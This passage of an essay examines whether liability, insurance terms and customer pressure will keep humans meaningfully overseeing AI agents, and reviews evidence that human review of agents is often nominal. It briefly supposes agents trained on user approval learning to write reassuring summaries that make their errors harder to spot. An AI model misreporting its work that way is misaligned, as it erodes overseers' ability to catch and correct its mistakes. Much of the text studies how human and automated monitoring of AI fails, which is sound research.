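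Exclusions can still encourage human review indirectly. A firm that keeps using AI without cover bears the full cost of its errors, so it has as much reason to check for them as a firm with a perfectly priced policy, as the last row of the first table shows. An exclusion may therefore lead a solvent firm to hire reviewers it wouldn't hire under silent cover at a flat premium. It gives no such incentive to a firm that couldn't pay the damages anyway, and it leaves that firm's victims with nobody to collect from.

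A human reviewer might also help a firm in court. Policyholder Pulse, which takes the policyholder's side, points out that courts read exclusions narrowly and have sometimes found cover where the injury could have happened without the excluded conduct. An accountancy firm could argue that its client lost money through an ordinary professional mistake, because a human accountant approved the bad return. But no leading case has yet established how courts will read the AI exclusions, so a firm that hired reviewers for this reason couldn't count on being covered.

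### Terms that take account of oversight

A 2025 report on professional liability by the Lloyd's Market Association provides the best example of a term that passes the test. According to Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan of the law firm Slaughter and May, an underwriter may be willing to cover a person's failure to notice an AI error, but won't cover a loss caused by a fault in the policyholder's own systems or software. If insurers apply that distinction, the accountancy firm is insured when its accountant misses a mistake in the agent's work, but may be uninsured when the agent files the return by itself.

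This gives the firm more reason to keep an accountant than to give the accountant enough time for the review, as do the legal incentives that Crootof and colleagues describe. The insurer can argue afterwards that a 20-second review was a sham, but unless the policy sets a standard of review, the firm gets most of the benefit just from having somebody who can be at fault.

Underwriters' questionnaires could better distinguish firms with strong controls from those without. Francis-Pike and colleagues say that underwriters have begun asking for evidence of acceptable-use policies, staff training and human-in-the-loop procedures, and that firms with strong controls are likely to get better prices and terms, though they give no figures for the discount. An insurer may also dispute a claim if the firm said on its questionnaire that people reviewed every output when they didn't.

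Trout and colleagues propose more probing questions, such as whether an agent recommends actions or carries them out, and how often reviewers override it. An override rate is useful only if the insurer also knows the agent's error rate. Reviewers would change 0.6% of returns if the agent got 1% wrong and they caught 60% of the mistakes, but also if it got 6% wrong and they caught only 10%. To tell careful reviewers from careless ones, the insurer would have to plant known errors or have experts recheck a sample.

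Underwriters may see little need to require human oversight of their clients' AI. In the mid-2025 Lloyd's survey, 89% of respondents who considered bad professional advice from AI thought their clients' existing risk management was adequate, though at most 19 people answered for any one scenario. The Lloyd's Market Association also commented that AI's benefits "cannot be fully realised" if people must constantly oversee its output. Yet in the association's *LMA Survey on AI Risk Management* (2026), over 60% of respondents said they required human review of AI outputs or decisions when they used AI themselves. That is evidence for the error-cost argument in insurers' own operations, but they don't seem to have made human review a general requirement for their customers.

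### What specialist AI insurers ask for

Specialist insurers can write such terms more freely because they design their policies for AI from the start. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has published more of its requirements than the others. Fortune (2025) reported that it launched with $15 million to build insurance, audits and certification for agents that act "without constant human oversight". *Underwriting the Agent Economy* has a lead author who works at AIUC.

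Its standard, AIUC-1, requires some human review. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, a company must test its agent before use, monitor risks in real time, arrange outside testing and flag high-risk outputs for a person to review. AIUC-1's own summary also mentions human review of "flagged outputs", along with formal approval processes and plans for AI failures. This rewards the selective review that made financial sense for the car insurer, but the benefit of such review depends on how well outputs are flagged, and flagging was poor in the systems that Chatrath and colleagues tested.

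AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It therefore earns money by certifying more agents, but loses money if the agents it insures cause large losses. The incentive to avoid those losses makes an insurer's certificate more credible than an ordinary consultant's, but that incentive will stay weak until claims arrive.

Other sellers require less human oversight. Testudo, which sells through Lloyd's, covers financial loss, injury and property damage from AI errors and promises no "invasive, time-consuming audits", according to Independent Agent. The same article says Munich Re and Armilla, which also sells through Lloyd's, offer generative AI cover. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that raised $10 million in October 2026, plans to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk,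 according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Its terms would distinguish between agents supervised by software and unsupervised agents.

Xu and colleagues go further and treat insurance as a replacement for routine human sign-off. They argue that companies keep people in the workflow partly so that someone is accountable for costly mistakes. If an insurer will pay for a mistake, the company needs a person only where the break-even rule calls for one. They tested this on records of 1,000 real coding tasks, intervening only where the expected saving justified it, and the average loss in the worst 5% of cases fell by 72%. The researchers set the dollar amounts by their own rules because there are no records of settled claims, so the result shows how well the method works under their assumptions.

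Xu and colleagues also conclude that an insurer can't price cover for an unrestricted general-purpose agent, because its past tasks are too weak a guide to its next one. To be insurable, the agent needs a defined role with limited permissions. Narayanan thinks an agent can't yet combine generality with two other properties. An insurer that followed Xu and colleagues would often give up generality first and let a narrow agent run without people.

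### Insurers as private regulators

People who expect insurance to make AI safer often point to electricity. In 1894 American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to study the fire hazards of electrical equipment. Its standards were voluntary, but shops and buyers came to expect its mark, and building codes later required certified products. Trout and colleagues want AI insurers to do something similar. The threat of lawsuits gives a firm only a vague reason to be careful, but an insurer can give it a list of precautions and a price for each. Nuclear insurers, for instance, vary premiums by up to about 40% depending on what safety engineers find.

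The comparison with appliance safety is better evidence that insurers would make AI safer than that they would keep humans in control. Underwriters Laboratories made appliances less likely to catch fire without requiring anyone to watch them. An AI insurer would likewise prefer whichever precaution prevents the most claims per dollar, which could be a spending limit, a backup or a second AI.

Insurers can regulate only the firms that buy from them. The insurance specialist Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover*, that most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies and many have lost AI cover without knowing it. The start-ups that Sotala expected to drop their human managers first also have the least to lose by going uninsured. Trout and colleagues cite workplace insurance as one of the main successes, and American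 injury rates did fall by half between 1926 and 1945, but that was after governments had made such insurance compulsory.

Competition can loosen insurers' terms. An insurer that demands proof of careful review may lose customers to one that doesn't, and Testudo already advertises that it has no intrusive audits. Brokers and lawyers also press for looser terms. Doyle has warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty", and the law firm Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* advises policyholders to negotiate exceptions for incidental AI use. An insurer under pressure to drop an exclusion can do so without requiring human review instead, even though neither Doyle nor Jones Day is asking for worse oversight.

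Large firms can insure themselves. The law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* suggests using a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures, to cover AI losses that ordinary insurers won't. A firm with a captive still pays for its own errors, so it has the same reason to keep reviewers as a firm facing an exclusion, but no outsider checks whether the reviewers do their job. Outside cover may also be too small for large firms. The specialist policies that Trout and colleagues found pay at most $50 million, about a fifth of what the jury awarded against Tesla.

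Even a well-informed insurer in a compulsory market would count only the losses that become claims. If a car insurer wrongly refuses drivers who never contest the refusal, those errors don't affect the premium for its own liability cover. An insurer will also support human review only as long as the reviewers reduce claims. If reviewers begin to overturn more good decisions than bad ones, the insurer will charge firms more for keeping them, much as some car insurers already charge less for automated driving.

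## Whether customers punish firms that automate

When a car insurer wrongly refuses a claim and the driver never contests it, no court or liability insurer makes the company pay. The driver can still switch to a competitor and tell friends to do the same. If enough drivers did that, premise 2 would hold without relying on the law, as the strong form of the error-cost argument requires.

Distrust of AI can mean what people say in surveys, what they choose when offered a person or a machine, or what they pay extra for. Most people say they distrust AI, but their choices and payments often don't match their survey answers. A firm loses money only through those choices and payments, so survey answers alone don't show that customers would leave a firm that automates.

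### What people say

Americans are especially wary of driverless cars. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in one (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). When YouGov asked 1,002 American adults in August 2025 to choose between two taxis with the same price and convenience, 78% chose the one with a human driver and only 9% chose the driverless one.

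In medicine, most patients want AI to help the doctor. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 13,806 patients in 43 countries. If AI and doctors were equally accurate, 73% would want both to work on the diagnosis and the doctor to make the final decision, 7% would want the doctor alone and 4% would want AI alone. About 70% also preferred an AI whose reasoning they could follow to a more accurate one whose reasoning they couldn't. Their preference for doctors therefore depends on more than error rates, and it might persist even if AI becomes more accurate.

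In a customer service survey of 3,566 customers by the research firm Gartner (2026), 87% said that companies using generative AI must offer a way to reach a human, although 50% said AI made their dealings with companies easier. But asking for access to a human is a much weaker demand than asking for a human to review decisions. An insurer could let its AI agent decide every claim and still meet the weaker demand by keeping a staffed phone line for people who complain.

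Survey answers also depend heavily on the question. Verint, which sells customer-service automation, surveyed 5,000 consumers and found that 61% preferred live agents. According to CX Dive, more than two-thirds of that group would switch to an automated service that could solve their problem, so at most about 20% of all respondents would insist on a person. Smart Customer Service's *85% of Consumers Prefer Interacting with Humans vs. AI Agents* reports that the research firm Metrigy found 80% would still prefer a human even if they knew that either could resolve the issue. Both results can be true because people often use a service they don't prefer.

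Regular AI users also worry about errors. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* draws on interviews an AI conducted with 80,508 Claude users in December 2025. Unreliability was the most common concern, raised by 26.7%. On decision-making, 37% complained about unreliability and 22% mentioned benefits. About four-fifths of those who complained had experienced the problem themselves. The sample includes only people who were still using Claude, so it can't show how many customers errors drive away.

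### What people choose and pay for

About half of American adults use AI chatbots, while 40% think AI will make society worse, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). In a Pew survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, 34% said they used chatbots for health. Of these users, 95% found the information at least somewhat helpful, according to *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026). Speed and low cost were common reasons for using chatbots, so some users may otherwise have had no advice.

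The contrast is sharpest for driverless taxis. Waymo, the largest American operator, went from 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025 to 500,000 in March 2026, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. Growth may have slowed since, because FutureSearch reports that Waymo still gave the figure as "over half a million" in November. Passengers chose Waymo even though it cost more than its rivals. The price-comparison app Obi (2026) found that the median Waymo ride in the San Francisco Bay Area cost $17.25, compared with $14.94 for Uber and $12.99 for Lyft.

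These passengers don't contradict the polls. Only 5% of Americans have ridden in a driverless car, and a company can fill its cars with the small minority who like the idea. The other 95% can't punish Waymo by refusing to become customers it doesn't yet need. Their views may also change with experience, since 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car were very or extremely comfortable with it, compared with 5% of everyone else. (People who were already comfortable were presumably also more likely to try one.)

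Customers who start using an automated service don't necessarily give up the human one. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* compared 268 Uber customers who started using Waymo with 9,493 who didn't. Both groups cut their Uber trips by about 13%, so the Waymo users seem mostly to have added Waymo rides to the Uber trips they would have taken anyway.

There is less evidence on what people will pay for a human. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies that asked people to choose between hypothetical health services with different features. Effectiveness mattered most in 17 of the 30 situations studied. In a survey, *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, about 37% of patients at one centre said they would pay extra for AI to look for diseases that a doctor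 might miss. They would be paying for AI in addition to a doctor, which is some support for keeping both.

*Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* describes an experiment by Longoni and colleagues that gives a better idea of how many customers a firm might lose through distrust. The researchers offered people a free stress diagnosis. When a human would make the diagnosis, 40% enrolled, but only 26% did when a computer would make it with the same accuracy, a relative drop of about 35%.

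Let *x* be the share of customers a firm loses by automating, *m* its profit per customer with human staff, and *s* its saving per customer. Automation pays if

(1 − *x*)(*m* + *s*) > *m*

or equivalently if *s*/*m* > *x*/(1 − *x*). When *x* is 35%, the saving has to exceed 54% of the original profit. Suppose a clinic charges $50 for a stress diagnosis and pays a human $20 to make it. Automation then pays if the computer costs less than about $3.85, which is easy to imagine. But a bank that earns $200 a year from each customer and saves only $10 by replacing its phone staff loses money if more than about 5% of customers leave. Distrust protects human staff best where they cost little compared with what a customer is worth.

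### After people see a mistake

Customers may react more strongly once they have seen AI fail. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to forecast things such as how well business students would do, based on their applications. Participants could tie their bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's. Some had first seen the model's forecasts and how they turned out. In the first experiment, most of this group chose the person, while most participants who hadn't seen the model perform chose the model. Seeing the model make mistakes made people less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human.

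Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found what looks like the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation*. In one experiment, people guessed someone's weight from a photograph and could revise their guess after receiving advice. Everyone got the same advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants moved about 45% of the way toward the algorithm's advice and about 30% of the way toward the human advice. A person who guessed 150 pounds and received advice of 170 would end up at 159 if told the advice came from an algorithm and 156 if told it came from people.

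The two findings are fairly compatible, because Logg's participants didn't see the algorithm make mistakes. Their preference for it weakened when the alternative was their own judgment, and professional forecasters gave its advice less weight than other people did. In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies, Qin and colleagues concluded that people favour AI for tasks where they think it is more capable than humans and see no need to tailor the decision to the individual. If either condition fails, they tend to prefer a person. That would explain why people accept AI advice on a stranger's weight more readily than a computer's diagnosis of their own stress.

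Aversion to algorithms should make visible errors costly for firms, which supports the error-cost argument for keeping humans involved. But firms may be able to reduce that aversion cheaply. In a later experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and it hardly mattered how much they could adjust them. Customers might likewise be content with a human who has little power to change an algorithm's decisions.

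### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is probably the best-known example of a firm that automated and then changed course. By December 2024 it had cut its workforce by 22% to 3,500, mostly by not replacing people who left, and it said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents (Fortune, 2024). In May 2025 chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said this approach had led to "lower quality" and that Klarna was hiring people again (Fortune, 2025). He wanted customers to know that "there will be always a human if you want" (Gizmodo).

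The reversal didn't reduce the AI's share of the work. By early 2026, Klarna said its AI was doing the work of more than 850 agents, a fifth more than before, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. The company planned to use people for its most valued customers and was testing human agents who could log in when demand rose. Customers gained access to a human, but there is no sign that people resumed checking the AI's routine answers.

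Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls. The Finance Sector Union said calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones, according to National Technology News' *CommBank reverses plans to replace call centre roles with AI*. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

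In August the bank admitted to Information Age that it had been wrong to call the jobs unnecessary. HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* reports that it let the 45 employees choose between keeping their jobs, moving elsewhere in the bank and leaving. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* quotes the union's warning that the fight was "far from over", and the union still expected further attempts to replace staff.

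Neither company published figures showing that customers had left. But Siemiatkowski blamed quality and mentioned the brand, so Klarna may have acted because it *expected* to lose customers, which would also count as market discipline. At Commonwealth Bank, the union exposed the mistake and probably forced the quick reversal. If the union was right about the calls, customers also mattered, because they were creating more work than the remaining staff could handle. When a bot fails to solve a problem, the repeat call can cost a bank money even if the customer stays.

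These two cases can't show how often firms regret automating. In a separate Gartner survey of 321 customer service leaders (2026), 31% had made or were planning AI-related layoffs through early 2027, while 85% were giving their human agents more responsibilities.

### When customers can discipline a firm

Customers can punish a firm for removing people only if they know that AI made the decision, can judge its quality and have somewhere else to go. These conditions hold to very different degrees:

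| Decision | Knows AI decided? | Can judge quality? | Has an alternative? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless taxi ride | Yes | Comfort, but hardly the crash risk | Yes |
| Bank's phone support | Usually | Mostly | Yes, with some effort |
| Refused insurance claim | Often not | Rarely | Only for the next policy |
| Rejected job application | Often not | Rarely | Other employers, perhaps with the same software |
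| Refused public benefit | Often not | Rarely | No |

Taxis come closest to meeting all three, and a growing number of customers are choosing driverless ones. Competition gives firms a reason to offer good service, but they need human staff for this only as long as people improve the service or customers value human contact for its own sake.

Many people don't know when AI is involved. In Pew's June survey, 46% of adults weren't sure whether their doctors had used AI in their care, and 53% felt they had little or no say over it (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*). Although 81% wanted to be told if AI was used to make a diagnosis, doctors may have a reason not to tell them. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* cites an experiment by Chen and Cui with 1,762 American adults, who were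 least willing to seek care from a doctor described as using AI extensively. Unless the law requires disclosure, a firm gains more by hiding its use of AI when customers distrust AI more.

A driver whose insurer wrongly refuses a $4,000 claim may not know that an AI agent made the decision, and can't easily tell whether other drivers with similar claims got paid. Changing insurers won't recover the money. Suppose the insurer makes $100 a year from each driver and would have kept this one for five more years. If the driver leaves, the insurer loses $500 in future profit but saves $4,000 on the claim. Unless the driver sues or complains successfully, the insurer loses money only if the refusal drives away more than eight such customers. It might even prefer to lose customers who make claims.

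Companies that make hiring software sell it to employers, so rejected applicants can't punish them by switching to a competitor. Employers can see when the software recommends a bad candidate, but they rarely learn how well the people they rejected would have done. Market pressure therefore mainly discourages bad hires and does little to protect good applicants from being wrongly rejected.

People who claim public benefits can't switch to a competing agency when an automated system makes mistakes. Between 2013 and 2015, a computer system called MiDAS helped Michigan's unemployment agency accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud, most of them wrongly. The accused could appeal, sue or complain to a politician.

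## Whether the human who is kept controls anything

The car insurer may keep its claims handlers because of a lawsuit, an insurance discount or the fear of losing customers. Premise 3, that the handlers save more than they cost, depends on their still finding the agent's mistakes. If they no longer do, nobody controls the agent, even though the insurer still pays people to watch it.

Suppose a handler has to approve 400 of the agent's decisions in an eight-hour day. Effective oversight takes time, information, skill and authority, and this job can limit all four. The handler gets 72 seconds per claim, a fifth of the six minutes in the break-even example. The screen shows the agent's summary and proposed payment, so if the agent overlooked a photograph, the handler probably will too. After two years of approving claims, the handler may have forgotten how to price a dented door. And if every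 rejection requires a written explanation and counts against a daily target, the handler has the authority to reject claims but is discouraged from using it.

Oversight is nominal if the reviewer lacks any one of expertise, time, information or authority. An expert with plenty of time can't catch an error in a photograph that never appears on the screen, and a handler who spots the error can't fix it without permission to stop the payment. The insurer can supply all four by spending money. They make it possible for a reviewer to catch and correct errors, but reviewers who have all four still let many through.

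### How attention and skill fade

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Designers automate the routine work and leave a person to take over when the machine fails. But the routine work kept that person in practice and aware of what was going on, so automating more of it leaves them less prepared to take over.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing an AI agent weakens the abilities that oversight requires, through automation bias, falling vigilance, approval fatigue and loss of skill.

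Automation bias usually means relying too much on a machine's output and discounting evidence against it. A biased handler may pay a fraudulent claim because the agent recommended it, or miss a doctored photograph because the agent didn't flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they thought well of AI.

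Some of this evidence may exaggerate automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online crowdworkers, who had no stake in the answers and earned more by working faster. Studies of experts doing their normal work found much weaker bias or none. These results are encouraging for hospitals, but a claims handler with 400 cases a day and a target to meet may have more in common with the crowdworkers.

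People become less vigilant because a long run of correct answers gives them little reason to expect a wrong one. If the agent makes one mistake in 5,000 claims, the handler will come across one about every two and a half working weeks. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes experiments in which people who got direct answers from an AI relied on it more over time. When it later gave them bad guidance, they were worse at noticing even obvious errors.

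Approval fatigue sets in when an agent keeps asking for permission and the user stops reading the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, which spares people from answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but the file can contain any code, so even an attentive user couldn't have made an informed choice.

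The standard example of lost skill is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in June 2009, which *A Better Way to Think About AI* (Autor and Manyika, 2025) recounts. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot switched off as designed, and the crew suddenly had to fly by hand. They had complete authority over the aircraft, but they had little recent practice at hand-flying, the instruments disagreed, and at least 19 warning and caution messages appeared. The crew put a working aircraft into a stall and did not recover, although they could have.

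The evidence that people lose skill by using AI agents is much weaker. Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on research into older automation, developers' accounts of their own experience, and early studies of people who write with AI. They also describe a feedback loop that nobody has yet shown at scale. Developers often train agents on signals of user approval. If tired users approve anything that reads well, training could teach agents to write reassuring summaries, which would make later errors harder to spot.

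### Radiologists who trusted the AI too little

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful experiment on professionals, which found a different problem. In it, 227 radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The standard for a correct answer was the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, since most of these conditions have no definitive test.

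The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history improved it by about 4%. The radiologists' estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's predictions, so they hadn't ignored it. The predictions improved their accuracy when the AI had high confidence that a disease was absent, and reduced it when the predictions were uncertain.

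To find out why, the researchers fitted a model of how each radiologist combined the two opinions. In simplified form, it is

log(final odds) = *b* × log(*A*) + *d* × log(own odds)

where *A* is the factor by which the AI's prediction ought to change the odds of disease. Somebody who reasons perfectly has *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and includes in *A* only what the AI adds to their own knowledge. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, with *b* below *d*, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

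Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 3 to 1. Taken alone, the AI's prediction would multiply the odds by 4. But the prediction is mostly based on the same shadow, so it should multiply them by only 1.5, which gives a probability of 82%. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice multiplies by 4 and gets odds of 12 to 1, or 92%. One who also gives the AI half its proper weight multiplies by 2 (the square root of 4) and gets 86%. The two mistakes partly cancel here, but they won't always.

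Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a hospital should send most cases either to a radiologist working without AI or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. The hospital would still employ radiologists, but it would let the AI decide some cases unchecked, because a check by these radiologists would add too little to justify their time.

The AI in this study was an academic model from 2019. The radiologists made their own diagnoses, which isn't quite the same as approving or rejecting a finished decision. They might also learn to use the tool better over the years.

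*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) similarly found that, across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

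The result depended heavily on which of them was stronger. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments that they discuss shows both effects:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
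| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The people judging birds and the people judging hotel reviews had the same formal authority over the AI. The bird group cut the error rate from 27% to 10%, the same net result as correcting 63% of the AI's errors without overturning any right answers. The hotel review group overturned more right answers than wrong ones, so using them would have left an employer worse off even if they had worked for free.

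### People overseeing agents

An agent's work is harder to check than a single prediction, because the mistake may be in any of dozens of steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 12 employees of a large technology firm supervised an agent that used a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts at it ended with a wrong answer, even though the participants could edit the plan, take over the browser and read a log of every step.

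The researchers then built a better display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. With 12 people in each study, the exact effects are uncertain, but better information doesn't guarantee better oversight.

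Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested 36 people on programming tasks. An AI agent wrote code that was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed automatic checks, and sometimes passed them despite a hidden defect. Participants readily noticed the visible failures, which the checks had already caught. They often missed the hidden defects, and were often highly confident when they did.

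The largest test of this kind comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result. Its programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask users to approve each potentially risky action unless they had changed the settings. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic classifier, blocked 89% of the same commands.

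The testers stopped only six, or about 5%, of the commands that the classifier missed. Using both the testers and the classifier would therefore have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have cared less than real users do. Anthropic also benefits when customers let its agent run longer. But neither point easily explains why the same kind of tester became so much worse as the session went on.

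As users gain experience with an AI agent, they seem to shift from approving its actions (being in the loop) to monitoring it and stepping in (being on the loop). Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it about 750 times. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%.

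Anthropic plausibly takes the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but only 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Monitoring also works only while the person is watching, and one AI user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed scrolled through YouTube while an agent worked.

### Keeping somebody to blame

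A firm that keeps people to limit its liability may not care how many errors they catch. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This person protects the company or its technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. Lawyers sometimes call such a person a *liability sponge*.

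In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person with a bicycle whom its software had failed to identify. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment five years later, as RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) recounts. The driver's job was to stay alert behind the wheel of a car that normally drove itself, which is the kind of job Bainbridge had warned about 35 years earlier. (The driver in the Tesla case took two-thirds of the blame, although there the jury made the company pay as well.)

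The threat of personal blame does not always make people check an AI's work. Lawyers are a good test because they are personally responsible for what they file. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and it invented several court decisions. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed and filed the document without reading any of the cases it cited. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. LoDuca had the skill and authority to stop the filing, and a few minutes in a legal database would have exposed the problem. Even after the case became famous, courts have had to keep punishing other lawyers for filing invented citations.

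These cases show that lawyers don't always check AI output even when they are personally liable for errors. But the cases can't show how much liability increases checking, because lawyers who catch an invented citation in time aren't brought before a judge for it.

Laws that directly require oversight have trouble specifying how good it must be. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the EU's law requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers "to remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on AI. The handler with 400 claims can be aware of this tendency and still have only 72 seconds for each claim. Nannini, Smith and colleagues add in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that by early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, so firms have had to work out what adequate oversight of an agent involves.

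### How a firm could make oversight effective

Defenders of human oversight can fairly reply that most of these studies tested people in badly designed jobs. RAND reports that participants showed less automation bias when researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

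Being accountable for accuracy is quite different from being in a moral crumple zone. A handler whose manager regularly checks how many errors they catch has a reason to look at every claim, while one who will be blamed only after a disaster can approve thousands of claims before anything happens, and probably assumes that nothing will. But accountability may not fix every kind of mistake. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists the chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy, and it made no significant difference, because the radiologists didn't know when to believe the AI and trying harder doesn't teach them that.

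To hold handlers accountable for accuracy, the insurer has to measure it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, or canaries, in the agent's output. If the insurer planted one false claim a day among the handler's 400, it would have 20 results after a month. A handler who catches 60% of errors would find about 12, and one who catches 13.6% would find about three. The checks would take 24 minutes of the handler's month. They would also help the handler stay vigilant, since the handler would come across an error every day instead of once every two and a half weeks.

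Firms could also ask people to make fewer, more meaningful decisions. Claude Code's users approve nearly every individual command, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole piece of work. Some of those users have probably just changed their minds about what they want, so the figure doesn't measure how often people catch errors. It does show that the same people who click through commands will read a plan and object to it.

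Mistakes matter less if somebody can undo them. In its February study, Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, and only 0.8% were classed as irreversible. If that is roughly right, a firm could let most actions go ahead, audit a sample afterwards, and reserve its reviewers' attention for the few it can't undo. The audits don't depend on anybody staying alert in the moment, and neither do the rotations and enforced breaks that Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

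The more thorough remedies are expensive. Having handlers price each claim before they see the agent's figure could stop them from simply agreeing with it, but they would then do the whole job by hand, and the agent would save the insurer almost nothing. Having handlers work without AI one day in ten would keep up their skills, but on those days the insurer would lose much of the time that the agent normally saves. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that tracking reviewers' behaviour is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike designs that make them think harder.

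These costs may be worthwhile for a firm that wants its reviewers to catch errors, but a firm that wants somebody to blame has no reason to pay them and may prefer not to know what share of errors its reviewers catch.

### What the cost argument secures

A firm that only minimises its costs may move from effective to nominal oversight as its agent improves. Suppose that, as before, a six-minute review costs $5 and catches 60% of errors, and each error costs the insurer $2,000. Suppose also that a 20-second glance costs 28 cents and catches 13.6% of errors, the same share as Anthropic's testers caught. If reviewers never overturn a correct decision, the six-minute review saves the insurer more money than the glance when the agent gets more than about one claim in 200 wrong. Between one in 200 and about one in 1,000, the glance saves more. Below that, both cost more than they save.

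In the middle range, a person still approves every claim, and the insurer can truthfully say so to courts, customers and its own liability insurer. But about 86% of the agent's errors still get through. If the approval also helps the insurer in court, the insurer will keep this brief review for longer. The cost argument then justifies employing someone to approve claims, and perhaps having someone on hand who could shut the system down if something went obviously wrong, but it doesn't secure human control over ordinary decisions, which was the purpose of keeping people.

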